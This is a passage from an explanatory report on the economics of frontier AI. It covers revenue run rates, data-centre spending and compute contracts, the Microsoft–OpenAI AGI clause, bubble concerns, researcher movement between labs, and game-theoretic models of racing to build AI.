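The lower figure is better supported. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said publicly that the company ended the third quarter with a run rate close to $50 billion. The quarter's revenue of $10 billion also fits the lower figure better. A run rate of $70 billion means about $5.8 billion a month. If OpenAI had earned that much in September, it would have earned only $4.2 billion in July and August combined, and September's sales would have been nearly triple the average of those two months. Axios's sources may have counted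 something else, such as signed contracts.

Run rates are easy to misread because each company defines its own. OpenAI combines active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and monthly subscription fees by 12. Both methods project the latest month over a full year, so a fast-growing company looks larger than it does in its accounts, and a sudden fall in revenue doesn't show until the next calculation.

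### The companies that build the data centres

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute, and Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta do much of the building. After their first-quarter results, these four planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. In July, Fortune reported that Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet had raised its plan to $195–205 billion.

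Capital spending is money spent on buildings and equipment during the year. A purchase commitment is a signed promise to pay for something the supplier hasn't yet delivered, and it stays off the balance sheet until then. Alphabet's commitments alone had reached $811 billion by the end of June, according to *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion* (Chang, 2026).

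Adding that to Anthropic's $901 billion would be a mistake. Sean (2026) points out in *Purchase Commitments, Explained* that the big buyers count their commitments differently. The same hardware can also be counted twice, once when Google orders servers and again when Anthropic promises to rent them.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend nearly seven times as much in 2026 as Anthropic and OpenAI together would take in over a year at their third-quarter pace. The four companies also use their data centres for their own products and for other customers, so demand from the two developers doesn't have to justify all the spending. But Anthropic and OpenAI are among the largest customers for the new capacity, and much of it would be hard to fill if either stopped growing.

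### How the contracts encourage the race

A developer has to order compute long before it knows who will use it. Anthropic links its mid-2026 revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. In December 2025, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*, Amodei described future demand as a "cone of uncertainty" so wide that mistakes were hard to avoid. Customers could go to competitors if he ordered too little, and revenue might not cover the bill if he ordered too much. He said Anthropic planned for growth near the 10th percentile, a level it expected to beat about nine times out of ten.

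Even then, Anthropic had ordered too little, so it had to buy the $5 billion of short-term compute. This gives it a reason to order more next time, which would also raise the amount it must earn.

The payment dates allow a rough estimate of how much. Between October 2027 and the end of 2030, Anthropic's existing commitments average:

($451.6 billion − $70.7 billion) / 3.25 years ≈ $117 billion a year

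Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. At that share, paying $117 billion a year would require revenue of about $200 billion, three times the third-quarter pace. Payments will be uneven and Anthropic will doubtless sign more contracts, but it could not afford what it has ordered if it only kept its current customers.

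$200 billion is also about a third of 1% of the roughly $60 trillion that the world's workers earn. An investor who believes that agents will soon do a noticeable part of that work would consider the contracts cautious. According to Mint, Anthropic cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion by 2031, and suggests that this is probably too low.

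Much of the new revenue would have to come from customers who hand over more of their work. Usage-based sales account for 79% of Anthropic's revenue, and customers pay by the token, so longer jobs bring in more, and a more capable agent can raise revenue without attracting new customers. The companies covered by Anthropic's retention measure, which excludes fixed-price consumer plans, spent about nine times as much in the third quarter as they had a year earlier.

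Many customers can also leave, since they have no long-term contract. Sales at both companies seem to follow the quality of their latest models quite closely. OpenAI's sales rose sharply after it launched GPT-6 in September, and the Journal's sources blamed the later stall largely on GPT-6.2's disappointing debut. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to users' dislike of several Opus models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Seasonal habits and the shortage of compute may also have contributed.

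Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute budget in the first half of 2026 on serving customers, and at least 66% on training, research and its own use of Claude. It wrote in its prospectus that staying at the frontier is "substantially dependent on our ability to secure compute". Research is hard to cut because better models bring in the money for the compute that the next models require.

If AI could do the research as well, a developer might improve its models faster than its rivals could. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that this is the company's core plan, which he calls "closing the loop", and that the business will lose to rivals if the plan fails. That is his paraphrase, but Anthropic itself lists "intense competition" among its main risks. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company also warns that a model which helps build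 its successor could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate properly.

Anthropic has some protection from shareholders who want faster growth. Its seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and as a public benefit corporation it must balance profit against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Neither arrangement changes its obligation to pay its suppliers.

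### When AGI was a contract term

Under Microsoft and OpenAI's original contract, Microsoft's licence covered only the technology that OpenAI developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board decided when AGI had arrived. Once the board declared AGI, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, would have lost access to OpenAI's most valuable systems. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI and Microsoft a reason to oppose the declaration.

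The Charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" was too vague to settle such a dispute. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial test the year before. Under this test, AGI would exist once OpenAI had built systems that could generate the maximum profit due to its early investors, about $100 billion. Profit is a poor measure of what a system can do, because a much weaker system might earn that sum from advertising, and one that could do every office job might earn little if competitors sold equally good systems at cost.

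The companies replaced these terms in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised and Microsoft ended up with a 27% stake. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those built after AGI. OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel confirmed that AGI had been reached.

In April 2026, the companies announced new terms that removed that reward. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030 regardless of technological progress, up to a total limit, and Microsoft's licence, which runs until 2032, is no longer exclusive. So when OpenAI announced in September that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, it could not have ended those payments by persuading a panel that it had built AGI. Persuading the panel could still have helped OpenAI attract customers and investors.

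### Whether it is a bubble

Critics think the boom is a bubble, in which investors pay for growth that profits will never justify. They point first to suppliers who invest in their own customers. Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic in 2023, and Anthropic spent much of it on their cloud services. This spending gave the suppliers revenue, and they also recorded profits on their stakes as Anthropic's valuation rose. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon reported a $9.5 billion pre-tax gain from Anthropic, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. Alphabet reported $10.7 billion in gains on shareholdings that included Anthropic. These were paper gains, which a fall in valuation could reverse.

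The arrangements have since grown. Alongside its public offering, Anthropic planned to sell $26 billion of shares to business partners including Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, which all supply it with chips or compute. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) describes a $63 billion deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys equipment from Broadcom and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic fails to pay and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom must pay the difference. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion.

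Broadcom could owe as much as $43 billion in this way. It has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes in place of lease payments, at 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions. If Anthropic ran into financial trouble, Broadcom could at once lose a customer, owe money to the lenders and hold notes from a struggling company. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School notes that such guarantees can make each lender safer while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

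Suppliers commonly lend to their customers, and there is nothing wrong with this if people outside the arrangement want the product. The best reply to the critics is that outsiders do want it. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times that of a year earlier, and nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying the cost of serving customers, or 66 cents after also paying for partner fees and marketing. So it is not, as some sceptics had suspected, selling each answer at a loss.

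Those margins leave out research, and a developer that stopped research would probably lose customers to better models within months. About a quarter of Anthropic's revenue also comes from five customers. Muppidi and Hirsch note in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that Anthropic doesn't name them. If any of them are also investors or suppliers, some of the revenue is circular too. Anthropic estimates that a further 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including rival developers that trained their models on Claude's answers.

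Investors and analysts disagree about Anthropic's prospects. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research Partners expects the company to make a profit within a quarter or two and then return to losses. Gavin Ezekowitz of BFA Global Investors, quoted in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), thinks the market is moving from "compute at any cost" to judging what the compute achieves. He expects Anthropic to benefit from the change.

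OpenAI's position is weaker. Its operating loss was 109% of revenue in the third quarter, down from about 150% in the second, and it recently cut both the size and the target valuation of its latest funding round. Two months of flat sales are too few to show a lasting decline, but OpenAI's commitments leave it little time to recover if sales stay flat through 2027. Oracle and Nvidia depend on it as a major customer.

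Competition could also push share prices down, even if the agents work well. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, and that its cuts preserved its margins because the models had become cheaper to run. OpenAI priced GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for high-volume work such as processing invoices, at half the price of two of its other models. If prices start to fall faster than costs, employers could get very useful agents while the investors who paid for the data centres lose money.

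## Researchers moving between companies

AI developers need people who know how to train models, as well as the compute to do it. Few people have this skill, and Meta reportedly offered one of them more than $200 million. US records show that AI researchers have been leaving universities for companies for two decades, and newer figures suggest that Anthropic has recently kept its staff better than its rivals. It is much less clear whether this movement speeds up the field.

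### Counting the moves

The most reliable figures come from employers' payroll reports. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) matched people who had published academic papers to the earnings records that American employers file for unemployment insurance. From 2001 to 2021, they followed 42,000 people who published mainly in AI or closely related fields. They counted a move whenever a researcher's main employer changed in the quarterly records, so the data include moves by people who never published again.

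Industry, meaning any employer other than a university, employed 48% of these researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019. By 2021, a researcher needed to earn $1.94 million a year to be in industry's top 1%, up from $595,000 in 2001 (both in 2015 dollars). At universities, the threshold rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. The records leave out unexercised share options and later gains on shares, so the real gap is probably wider.

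Akcigit and colleagues also compared people who left universities for industry with similar people who moved from one university to another. Three years later, those in industry were writing about 65% fewer papers a year than the comparison would predict, and earning 63% more. They obtained about six times as many patents, but from a low base, and their chance of obtaining any patent in a given year rose by only six percentage points.

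An earlier study, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), worked out people's careers from the employers they listed on their papers. Of 60,701 researchers, only 3% had worked solely in industry and another 8% had moved there from a university. The samples differ, but much of the gap with the payroll figures probably comes from the method, which misses moves by people who stopped publishing when they joined a company.

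Neither study covers the years since ChatGPT, so figures for frontier developers come from online profiles. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to calculate retention rates, the share of people hired in a given period who are still at the company at a later date. In August 2026, the British firm Zeki Data used public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies to calculate how many people joined for each one who left. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the results.

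| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Joiners for each leaver (Zeki Data, from Nolan) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, comes second on one measure and last on the other, partly because they cover different years. Anthropic's 80% retention rate is for people it hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Anthropic was very young then, and if it hired 200 people in that time, chance could move the result by five or six points either way, so its two-point lead over DeepMind means little. The Pragmatic Engineer has since repeated these retention rates, but SignalFire's latest annual report (2026) gives no new ones for these companies.

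The number of joiners for each leaver also depends heavily on how fast a company is growing:

joiners per leaver = 1 + growth rate / leaving rate

A fast-growing company has more joiners per leaver than a slow-growing one, even if both lose the same share of their staff. If two companies each lose 10% of their staff in a year, one that grows by 20% has 3 joiners for each leaver, and one that grows by 150% has 16. Zeki puts annual growth in these jobs at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. With the ratios in the table, that would mean Anthropic lost about 7% of its starting staff in a year and OpenAI about 21%. This is a rough estimate, since the growth rates and ratios may cover different periods, but it suggests that Anthropic kept staff better as well as hiring faster.

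SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) put Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta much closer together, at two or three engineers hired for each one lost. It counted software engineers of all kinds, whereas Zeki counted mainly people who build or study AI models. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were still too small and too new to judge their retention well.

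SignalFire's best-known finding is that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. SignalFire doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of each company. If a company with 4,000 engineers and one with 1,000 each lost 2% of them to the other, 80 would leave the larger company and 20 the smaller, a ratio of four to one even though engineers at both were equally likely to switch.

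Zeki found that 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind probably has more specialists in language models and multimodal systems, which handle pictures and sound as well as text, than it did before. Zeki reported a net loss of this expertise because these specialists made up a larger share of leavers (19.2%) than of joiners (15.6%). But DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one it lost, so about 31 of these specialists joined for every 19 who left.

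Tallies from press reports vary even more, because journalists can count only the moves they hear about, which mostly involve famous people. About a dozen leading AI researchers and engineers left Apple for rivals in 2025, according to *스케일AI에 143억달러·팡에 2억달러 이상…기업 인수급 AI 인재 쟁탈전* in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI alone. Both figures can be right, since the larger one isn't limited to AI researchers or to one year. Departures also make better news than arrivals, so a reader could easily think that DeepMind is shrinking.

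### Meta's offers

Companies pay so much for a few researchers because hardly anyone has trained one of the largest models. An AI recruiter quoted by Segye Ilbo estimated that only 1,000 people, or 2,000 at most, can build such a model and put it into use. These researchers know things that aren't in their papers and code, such as which training data they threw away and which experiments failed. Someone who remembers a rival's failed experiments can save a new employer the cost of repeating them.

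Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began contacting researchers himself in June 2025. He believed that research on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, needed the smallest group that could hold the whole system in their heads. On 12 June, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake. Scale AI stayed independent, but its co-founder Alexandr Wang left to lead Meta's new laboratory, and some of his staff went with him. By the end of the month, reports had named eight OpenAI researchers who were joining Meta. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told staff it felt as if somebody had broken into their home and stolen something.

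The size of the offers is disputed. Altman claimed that Meta had offered some of his employees $100 million to sign and more than that in annual pay. People at Meta said he was exaggerating the usual terms, and Lucas Beyer, a researcher who moved, said he had not received a $100 million signing bonus. WIRED reported offers of up to $300 million over four years, and Meta said such reports misrepresented the packages. The $200 million offer, spread over several years, reportedly went to Ruoming Pang, who led the team that built Apple's AI models.

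None of these contracts is public. Altman had reason to exaggerate the offers, since a huge figure suggested that only an absurd sum could tempt his staff away, and Meta had reason to understate them so that other recruits wouldn't expect as much. A package can also consist largely of shares that the researcher receives only after staying for years, so "an offer of $100 million" may describe very different deals. Other reported figures are much lower. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reports that some top OpenAI researchers could earn more than $10 million a year.

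Meta set up its laboratory less than 20 days after announcing the Scale AI deal, so a company with enough money can assemble a team very quickly. But Axios reports that several of the recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. Meta's recruiting also did a good deal of damage at Apple, where Pang's team had only 50 to 60 people and several followed him to Meta. Apple had to replace him and reorganise the team under new managers.

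### Thinking Machines and the pull of shares

Thinking Machines Lab, co-founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of about $12 billion, but three of its co-founders then left. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta later that year. In January 2026, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI, along with Sam Schoenholz, another early member of the team.

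The companies disagreed about how Zoph left. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, cite a report that Murati told staff she had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". OpenAI's Fidji Simo said his hiring had been in progress for weeks and OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns. A fourth co-founder, Lilian Weng, left in the summer, saying the role was taking a toll on her health. Days later, The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI.

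Technology companies usually pay researchers partly in shares that vest in instalments over several years, and researchers who leave lose the shares that have not vested. Suppose a researcher joins a start-up for $8 million in shares over four years. If she leaves after one year, she gives up $6 million, or $30 million if the company's value has risen fivefold. A rival has to offer at least that much to make the move worthwhile, but it can offer far less if she doubts that the shares will ever be worth anything.

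Thinking Machines was at a disadvantage in keeping researchers. Kahn and Goldman note that Google and Meta could offer shares that employees could turn into cash within months, while OpenAI and Anthropic were talking about listing on the stock market. One anonymous former OpenAI researcher in touch with the start-up's staff told Kahn and Goldman that money explained most of the departures, but also mentioned earlier frustration over what products the company would make. Newer laboratories also struggle to get enough chips, because suppliers serve the largest buyers first.

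A stock-market listing helps a company recruit, but it also lets employees sell their shares, and Anthropic's prospectus warns that some may become too rich to need the job. Amodei has worried that new recruits are coming for the money rather than the mission, according to a source quoted by Axios.

### Shazeer and licence-and-hire deals

Noam Shazeer helped write the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design that today's language models are based on. He left Google to found Character.AI, a chatbot company. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring him back with a team of his researchers, without buying the company.

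Google had used a simpler method in 2013, when it bought the whole of DNNresearch, which had no product and three researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students. Segye Ilbo's *연봉 격차 넘어 GPU·데이터까지… 최전선 AI 연구도 기업 중심으로* describes the purchase. A licence-and-hire deal lets the larger company avoid taking on products and staff it doesn't want, and may spare it a long wait for merger approval. The start-up's investors get some of their money back from the licence fee. But the remaining employees carry on without the people who made the company valuable, and competition can suffer as much as it would from a takeover. Meta's deal with Scale AI had a similar effect, though Meta bought a minority stake instead of a licence.

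Neither kind of deal can make a researcher stay for long. In June 2026, less than two years after his return, Shazeer announced that he was leaving for OpenAI, Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026) reported. He was by then one of Gemini's leaders. Shortly before, he had told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*.

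The timing of Noam Shazeer's move to OpenAI suggests that compute played a part but doesn't prove it. In a public post quoted in Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026), he called the decision difficult and praised his colleagues at Google. OpenAI was also preparing to list its shares, which gave him a possible financial reason to join.

Other researchers have said they left Google because they lacked compute. Andrew Dai found that Gemini could not tell from photographs who was winning a board game, and wanted to build a model that understood images better. He told the Los Angeles Times (*Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, 2026) that he had concluded he would have to leave Google to get enough compute for this. Google sells compute to other companies and needs it for its own search engine, so researchers with speculative projects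 compete with paying customers for it. Google replied that it balances customers' needs with long-term research.

### Jumper and the AlphaFold team

John Jumper left DeepMind for Anthropic the same week Shazeer announced his move. Jumper had been at DeepMind for nearly nine years, according to *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (Singh, 2026). He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* argued that Google's problem might not be pay if neither money nor prestige could keep such people.

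Part of the explanation may be that DeepMind had changed. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". DeepMind also moved most of the original AlphaFold authors to other projects and dissolved the team. Thirteen of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors have left DeepMind. Two of them, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed Jumper to Anthropic.

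Science may lose little from the breakup of the AlphaFold team. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* points out that AlphaFold had largely done what its makers designed it to do, and that outside researchers were already continuing the work. They could do this because DeepMind had published a great deal about AlphaFold. If a company breaks up a team that has kept its methods secret, outsiders can't continue its work in the same way.

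### Non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a competitor for a set time. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, enforces almost none of these clauses in employment contracts, so a researcher can resign and start at a rival within days. British courts can enforce one if it protects a legitimate business interest and lasts no longer than reasonably necessary. According to Nolan, DeepMind, based in London, has reportedly held some researchers to clauses of six to twelve months, on full pay but with no work to do.

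Models improve so quickly that after twelve months at home, much of what a researcher knew about her employer's latest model will be out of date, though she will still have her judgement and general skill. The best ARC-AGI-3 score, with every model tested under the same conditions, rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months. The clauses may also put people off joining. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced engineering hires that Zeki counted across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 it made only 18.6% of them. Nobody has shown that the clauses contributed to this fall, and new competitors such as Mistral are a more obvious cause.

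Even in California, employees may not take trade secrets with them. They can use general skills they learned at work, but not confidential documents or designs. The line is hard to draw when the most valuable knowledge is a memory of which experiments failed. Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates.

### Why researchers move

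Each of the usual explanations fits some cases. Pay seems to have mattered most at Thinking Machines, and compute mattered to Dai. Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 and criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Adler and Pritzel followed Jumper, and Pang's colleagues followed him, which suggests that people care a lot about who they work with.

These motives are hard to separate. A researcher who follows a colleague to Meta also gets Meta's pay, and one who moves for compute also joins a company that may soon go public. People announcing a move tend to mention the mission and their colleagues, while recruiters and financial advisers hear mostly about pay, so neither group gives a representative account of why people move.

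Anthropic is the best evidence that mission keeps researchers at a company, but that evidence is weaker than it looks. According to OODA Loop, Amodei refused to match Meta's offers because he thought it unfair to equally talented staff whom Meta had not approached, and people stayed anyway. But Anthropic's valuation more than quintupled between September 2025 and May 2026, so anyone who left before their shares vested gave up a lot of money. Either loyalty to the mission or the value of the shares could explain why few people left. Departure rates will be a better test of loyalty once staff have been able to sell their shares and can afford to leave.

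Pay is probably less of a reason to move for researchers who are already rich. An extra $50 million would change most researchers' lives but is unlikely to matter much to someone with several hundred million, who may care more about having enough chips to try an idea. Younger researchers may feel growing pressure to take the money. Axios reports that some fear their expertise will lose value as AI does more of the work of building AI.

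### Does movement speed up the field?

When a researcher changes companies, her new colleagues learn what she knows and her old colleagues still know it, so each move should increase what people in the field know overall. This matters more as companies publish less. DeepMind introduced a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI, according to a Financial Times report that Nolan cites. The effect of these moves can be large. A group of people who left OpenAI in 2021 built Anthropic, one of OpenAI's two closest rivals.

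Moves from universities to companies reduce the amount of research made public. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, matched about 150,000 computer scientists to their online career profiles. They compared people who joined one of six large technology firms with people who took tenure-track university jobs, which can lead to a permanent post. Five years after the move, those at the firms were publishing about 57% less than would be expected from the comparison. They estimate that this results in about 1,000 fewer public AI papers a year worldwide.

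Miserocchi and colleagues treat that number with caution. Researchers who joined a large firm had been publishing more and more before they moved, perhaps to impress recruiters, and some of the later fall may have been a return to normal. After moving, they also produced more highly cited AI papers, though fewer in other areas of computer science. The public may therefore be losing mostly ordinary AI papers. The study doesn't count discoveries kept inside the firm, so it can't show whether these researchers did less research or only published less of it.

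There is no comparable study of moves between frontier developers. The Chinese developers offer a partial test, because Kahn and Goldman observe that companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI built competitive models without recruiting from the same pool of people. So a company can catch up without hiring its rivals' staff, by learning from published papers and openly available models or by training on the answers of a rival's model, as some developers have probably done with Claude. Hiring may still be the quickest way to learn what a competitor has not published.

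The evidence of disruption is also thin. Apple had to reorganise a team, and Axios notes that frequent departures can interrupt projects and unsettle the people who stay. eWeek's *Google AI Talent Losses Raise Stakes for Gemini* (2026) found no visible stall in Gemini's use after Shazeer and Jumper announced their departures. But it appeared less than a week later, and losing a leading researcher would affect the next model, not how many people use the current one.

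Some researchers leave the main race to start their own companies. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the game-playing system AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for many years, left with three colleagues in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop. Such departures may slow Gemini's development a little and give the field more approaches to try. If one of those approaches works, the larger developers will probably try to hire the people behind it.

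Movement between companies probably speeds up the followers more than it slows the leaders, because one recruit can pass on years of lessons while the old team keeps most of its members and all of its records. A developer that is ahead because of a secret method may therefore not stay ahead for long. A lead in compute is harder to lose this way, because the company keeps its data centres when researchers leave.

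## Models of a race between developers

A developer has a reason to hurry if rivals can reduce its lead by hiring the right people or buying more compute, and hurrying can mean taking less care. In most mathematical models of this trade-off, competition makes the technology more dangerous, but theorists disagree about whether a close race is worse than an uneven one and whether companies should know how far their rivals have got.

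### Patent races

Economists first studied such races in the context of patents. IPdigIT (2014), a site on the economics of intellectual property, traces the subject to Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) and a 1980 paper by Lee and Wilde. The central question is whether firms racing for a patent do too much or too little research.

Suppose a new drug is worth $100 million, only the first firm to find it gets the patent, and any firm can look for it at a cost of $30 million. One firm working alone would gain $70 million. A second firm has an even chance of winning, so it expects to gain $20 million and joins. A third expects to gain about $3 million and joins too. Together they spend $90 million on a drug that one of them could have found for $30 million. Each firm counts its own chance of winning but ignores that this chance comes largely from reducing the others' chances.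 Society may get the drug sooner, but that has to be worth at least $60 million to justify the extra spending.

Firms can also do too little research, because an inventor rarely captures all the benefit of an invention. And if the losers can profit by imitating the winner, economists can no longer be sure that firms spend too much overall.

In a patent race, most of the waste is the losers' research. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) contrasts this with a race for a dangerous technology, where the main loss comes from competitors cutting corners on safety and causing accidents that hurt everyone.

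### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put that danger into a very simple model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score wins:

score = c − s

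The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference because the losers never finish their AIs.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds another team winning. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care which team wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

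Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. So if μ is 0.1, the weakest team can beat the strongest by being reckless, but if μ is 10, recklessness will seldom change the result. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

### The leader's safety level

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen safety level s. The runner-up can accept defeat, in which case the leader succeeds with probability s and the runner-up's expected payoff is s(1 − e). Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. It has no reason to overtake as long as:

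s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula without showing the derivation.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its safety level to just under 0.2, for a payoff of about 0.2. Losing would also give it 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader had chosen 0.6, the runner-up would have overtaken it, because winning with a safety level of almost 0.4 would pay more than the 0.3 it would get from losing.

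| Chance of disaster | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Lead of 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Lead of 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The runner-up always loses, but its willingness to cut corners determines how careful the winner can be. Nobody has a scale for measuring capability or enmity, so the percentages are not forecasts. But the formula suggests that only the ratio of the leader's lead to the enmity between the teams matters, so halving the enmity makes the leader as much safer as doubling its lead.

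### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average danger over the teams' random capabilities, for any number of teams and three levels of knowledge. The table shows the results of their formulas when μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% |
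| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams increase the risk in all three rows. When teams know nothing, this happens because one team among five will probably lose whatever it does, so it has little to fear from its own AI, while a small cut in safety improves its chances just as much as it would with two teams. However, extra teams reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With μ at 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

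Total ignorance is always the safest condition, because a team that can't tell whether it is behind has no special reason to gamble. Which of the other two conditions is safer varies. Teams that know everyone's capability may relax if they find they are far apart, or abandon their precautions if they find they are nearly level. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ at 2, the risk is 42% under public knowledge and 33% under the other condition.

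This result is awkward for people who want AI companies to be open about their progress. But the teams in this model choose only once and cannot respond to one another, which affects the result.

### When safety research raises the risk

Stafford and colleagues model a race between two states over many periods. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, or use the technology as it stands. If it uses the technology, it chooses between a cautious version and a more powerful, riskier one.

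Suppose the cautious version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and the powerful one 30%. A state might think 30% is too much and settle for the cautious version. Safety researchers then halve the danger of the powerful version to 15%. The state now decides to use it, and the risk of disaster triples from 5% to 15%. If the researchers had cut the danger to 3%, the risk would have fallen. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. It is less of a problem between bitter enemies, who would have used the powerful version anyway and so benefit from any improvement in its safety.

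Their findings on close races also differ from Armstrong's. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is very weak, the laggard holds back, and the danger rises if it catches up. But a laggard that is both hostile and fairly capable will gamble on a technology it doesn't understand. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner too far back to win honestly but close enough to win by cheating. In this case, the danger falls once the laggard draws level.

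Stafford and Trager (2022) show in *The IAEA Solution* that a leader can sometimes benefit from sharing other discoveries with a laggard that promises not to pursue one dangerous technology. When being first is very valuable, this works only if the gap between them is moderate.

### How many companies, with how much compute

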